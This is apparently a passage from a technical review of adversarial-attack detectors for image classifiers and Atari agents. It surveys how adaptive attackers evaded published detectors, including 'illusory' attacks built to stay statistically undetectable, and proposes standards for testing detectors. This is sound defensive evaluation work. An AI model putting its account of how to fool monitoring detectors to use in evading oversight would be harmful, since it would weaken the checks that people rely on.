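All these calculations assume a fixed detection rate, but an attacker who knows about the detector may be able to lower it. Most of the evidence for this comes from image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They considered attackers who knew nothing about the detector, others who knew its type but not its exact parameters, and others who knew everything about it.

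Six of the ten detectors worked much less well than their developers had believed, even against attackers who knew nothing about them. Results on simple images were also a poor guide to results on harder ones. Two of the ten, trained on labelled samples to recognise adversarial examples, caught about 98% of the attacks on digits. On photographs, for which their developers had made no claims, they could reach 70% only with a false positive rate of 40%. Against attackers with full knowledge of them, five of the ten detectors gave no protection, three gave a little and two helped only on simple images.

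The most resistant detector switched off random parts of the classifier and measured how much its answers varied. An attacker with full knowledge evaded it 98% of the time. On photographs, this took changes about five times as large as without the detector, but people still couldn't see them. Lin and colleagues used a detector of this type as one of the baselines for visual foresight, so outperforming that baseline is little evidence of how visual foresight would do against an attacker who knew about it.

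After 2017, researchers tested their own defences against adaptive attackers much more often, but this did not solve the problem. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences published at leading conferences. Nearly all the developers had tested against adaptive attacks, yet the paper broke all thirteen defences with attacks that were consistently simpler than those the developers had tried. One of the thirteen was the detector by Roth and colleagues that later served as the baseline for SO-INRD.

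No single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing can't be automated. They claim that the original tests were too weak to show the worth of the ideas behind the defences, not that the ideas are worthless. The same caution applies to SO-INRD's detection rates of 38–85% against an informed attacker.

Recent work suggests that activation-based detectors have this weakness too. In a July 2026 preprint, Borji tested one that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* had proposed for Atari agents. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught all the altered images when the attacker ignored it and none when the attacker took it into account. The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. A second detector fitted to different data also caught none,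 so the attacker needed to know only the type of detector.

Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, Borji's images are altered so heavily that people can't recognise them, but the classifier still gives them the original, correct label. An attacker allowed to change an image that much has far more freedom than one limited to a few grey levels. The result therefore shows that this distance can fail completely as a safeguard, but not how often it fails against small perturbations in a game.

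A universal perturbation also gives the attacker less freedom than a separate pattern for each image, because the same pattern would have to make the agent play badly and evade the detector in thousands of different states. Co and colleagues found some sign of a trade-off between these two goals when they tested HyperNeuron on image classifiers. But none of the tests of detectors for game-playing agents described here included an adaptive universal perturbation, so the size of this effect in games is unknown.

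### How detectable an attack is in principle

Testing one detector after another can't show whether a better one might succeed. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore define detectability as a property of the attack itself, in work presented at the conference ICLR in 2024. They compare everything the agent would observe and do over an episode without an attack, with probability distribution $\rho$, and with the attack $\nu$, with distribution $\rho_\nu$. An attack is $\epsilon$-illusory if it lowers the agent's return as much as possible subject to

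$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the statistical difference between whole episodes and has nothing to do with the perturbation bound on pixels.

The definition is useful because the divergence limits every possible detector. If a detector has a false positive rate $F$ and a true positive rate $R$, then

$$F\ln\frac{F}{R} + (1-F)\ln\frac{1-F}{1-R} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_\nu).$$

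If the divergence is zero, $R$ must equal $F$, so the detector does no better than random alarms. With a divergence of 0.1 nats per episode and a false positive rate of 5%, a detector can catch at most about 21% of attacked episodes. Catching 95% at the same false positive rate requires at least 2.65 nats.

The divergence of an episode is the sum of the contributions from its steps, each measured given what has happened before. Over 2,000 steps, an average of only 0.0013 nats per step adds up to 2.65. A disturbance that is practically undetectable in any one state may therefore be detectable over a game. (The inequality sets a limit on what detectors can do, and a real detector may fall well short of it.)

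An attacker may have to do less damage to stay undetectable. In a single-decision example from Franzmeyer and colleagues, the agent's expected return is 1 without an attack, 0 under an unrestricted attack, and 1/6 under an attack that no detector could catch.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attacks on four simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to running, with 200 test episodes for each of five random seeds. They trained the detector only on clean episodes. It caught close to 100% of the ordinary attacks with a large perturbation budget but very few of the illusory ones. To include detection in the measure of damage, they set the attacker's score to zero in every flagged episode. With this adjustment, the ordinary attacks scored close to zero and the illusory attacks had the highest average score. The adjustment doesn't account for clean episodes stopped by mistake.

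By this definition, the universal perturbations in the Atari experiments are easy to detect. They add the same pattern to every frame, and the game almost never produces such frames without an attack. The distributions of clean and attacked frames therefore hardly overlap, so the divergence is infinite or nearly so, and an ideal detector could decide after one frame. The missed attacks in the published tests must then be due to the detectors' limits.

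The limit is different for a detector that uses only part of the available information. AD3 records only actions, so it can't detect a perturbation that changes none of them. A real camera would also add some random noise to every image, which could make the distributions of clean and perturbed images overlap.

### What a sound test would report

Carlini and Wagner recommend that developers report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the full ROC curve. They also recommend testing against strong iterative attacks as well as fast ones like FGSM, using more than one dataset, and publishing the source code. For a game-playing agent, developers should report the rates per game as well as per state, because only the per-game rate shows how often the detector would interrupt clean play. Developers should also report confidence intervals and the numbers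 of clean games, attacked games and separately trained agents in the test.

Claiming a lower false positive rate requires testing on more clean games. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% per game, the detector must get through 299 independent clean games without a false alarm. That is about 11 hours of play at normal speed if each game lasts 2,000 steps. For a rate below 0.1%, it takes 2,995 games, or about 111 hours. An emulator can run much faster than normal speed, so tests of this size are practical for Atari. The developers should use one set of games to fit the detector, another to choose its threshold and a third only for the final scores.

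The test should include universal perturbations that are present from the first frame, with the bound and pixel scale stated, and attacks that perturb only some of the frames. For each, it should report the delay before the alarm and the score the agent had lost by then. It should report precision with an assumed attack rate, such as one game in 1,000, because the share of attacked games in a laboratory test isn't evidence of how common attacks are elsewhere.

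An average over several attacks can hide the one that works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends running many attacks and counting only the most successful one for each input. On Robotank, SO-INRD's detection rates ranged from 71% to nearly 100% across six attacks. If an attacker could choose the least detectable attack for each state, the rate would be at most 71%, and it could be as low as 37% if the six attacks escaped detection in different states.

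The adaptive attack should come last, after the developers have finalized every part of the detector. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares this step to scoring a model on test data. If the developers change the detector because of the result, they need a new adaptive attack designed for the new version. Given the results from 2017 and 2020, researchers who did not build the detector should run at least one such test.
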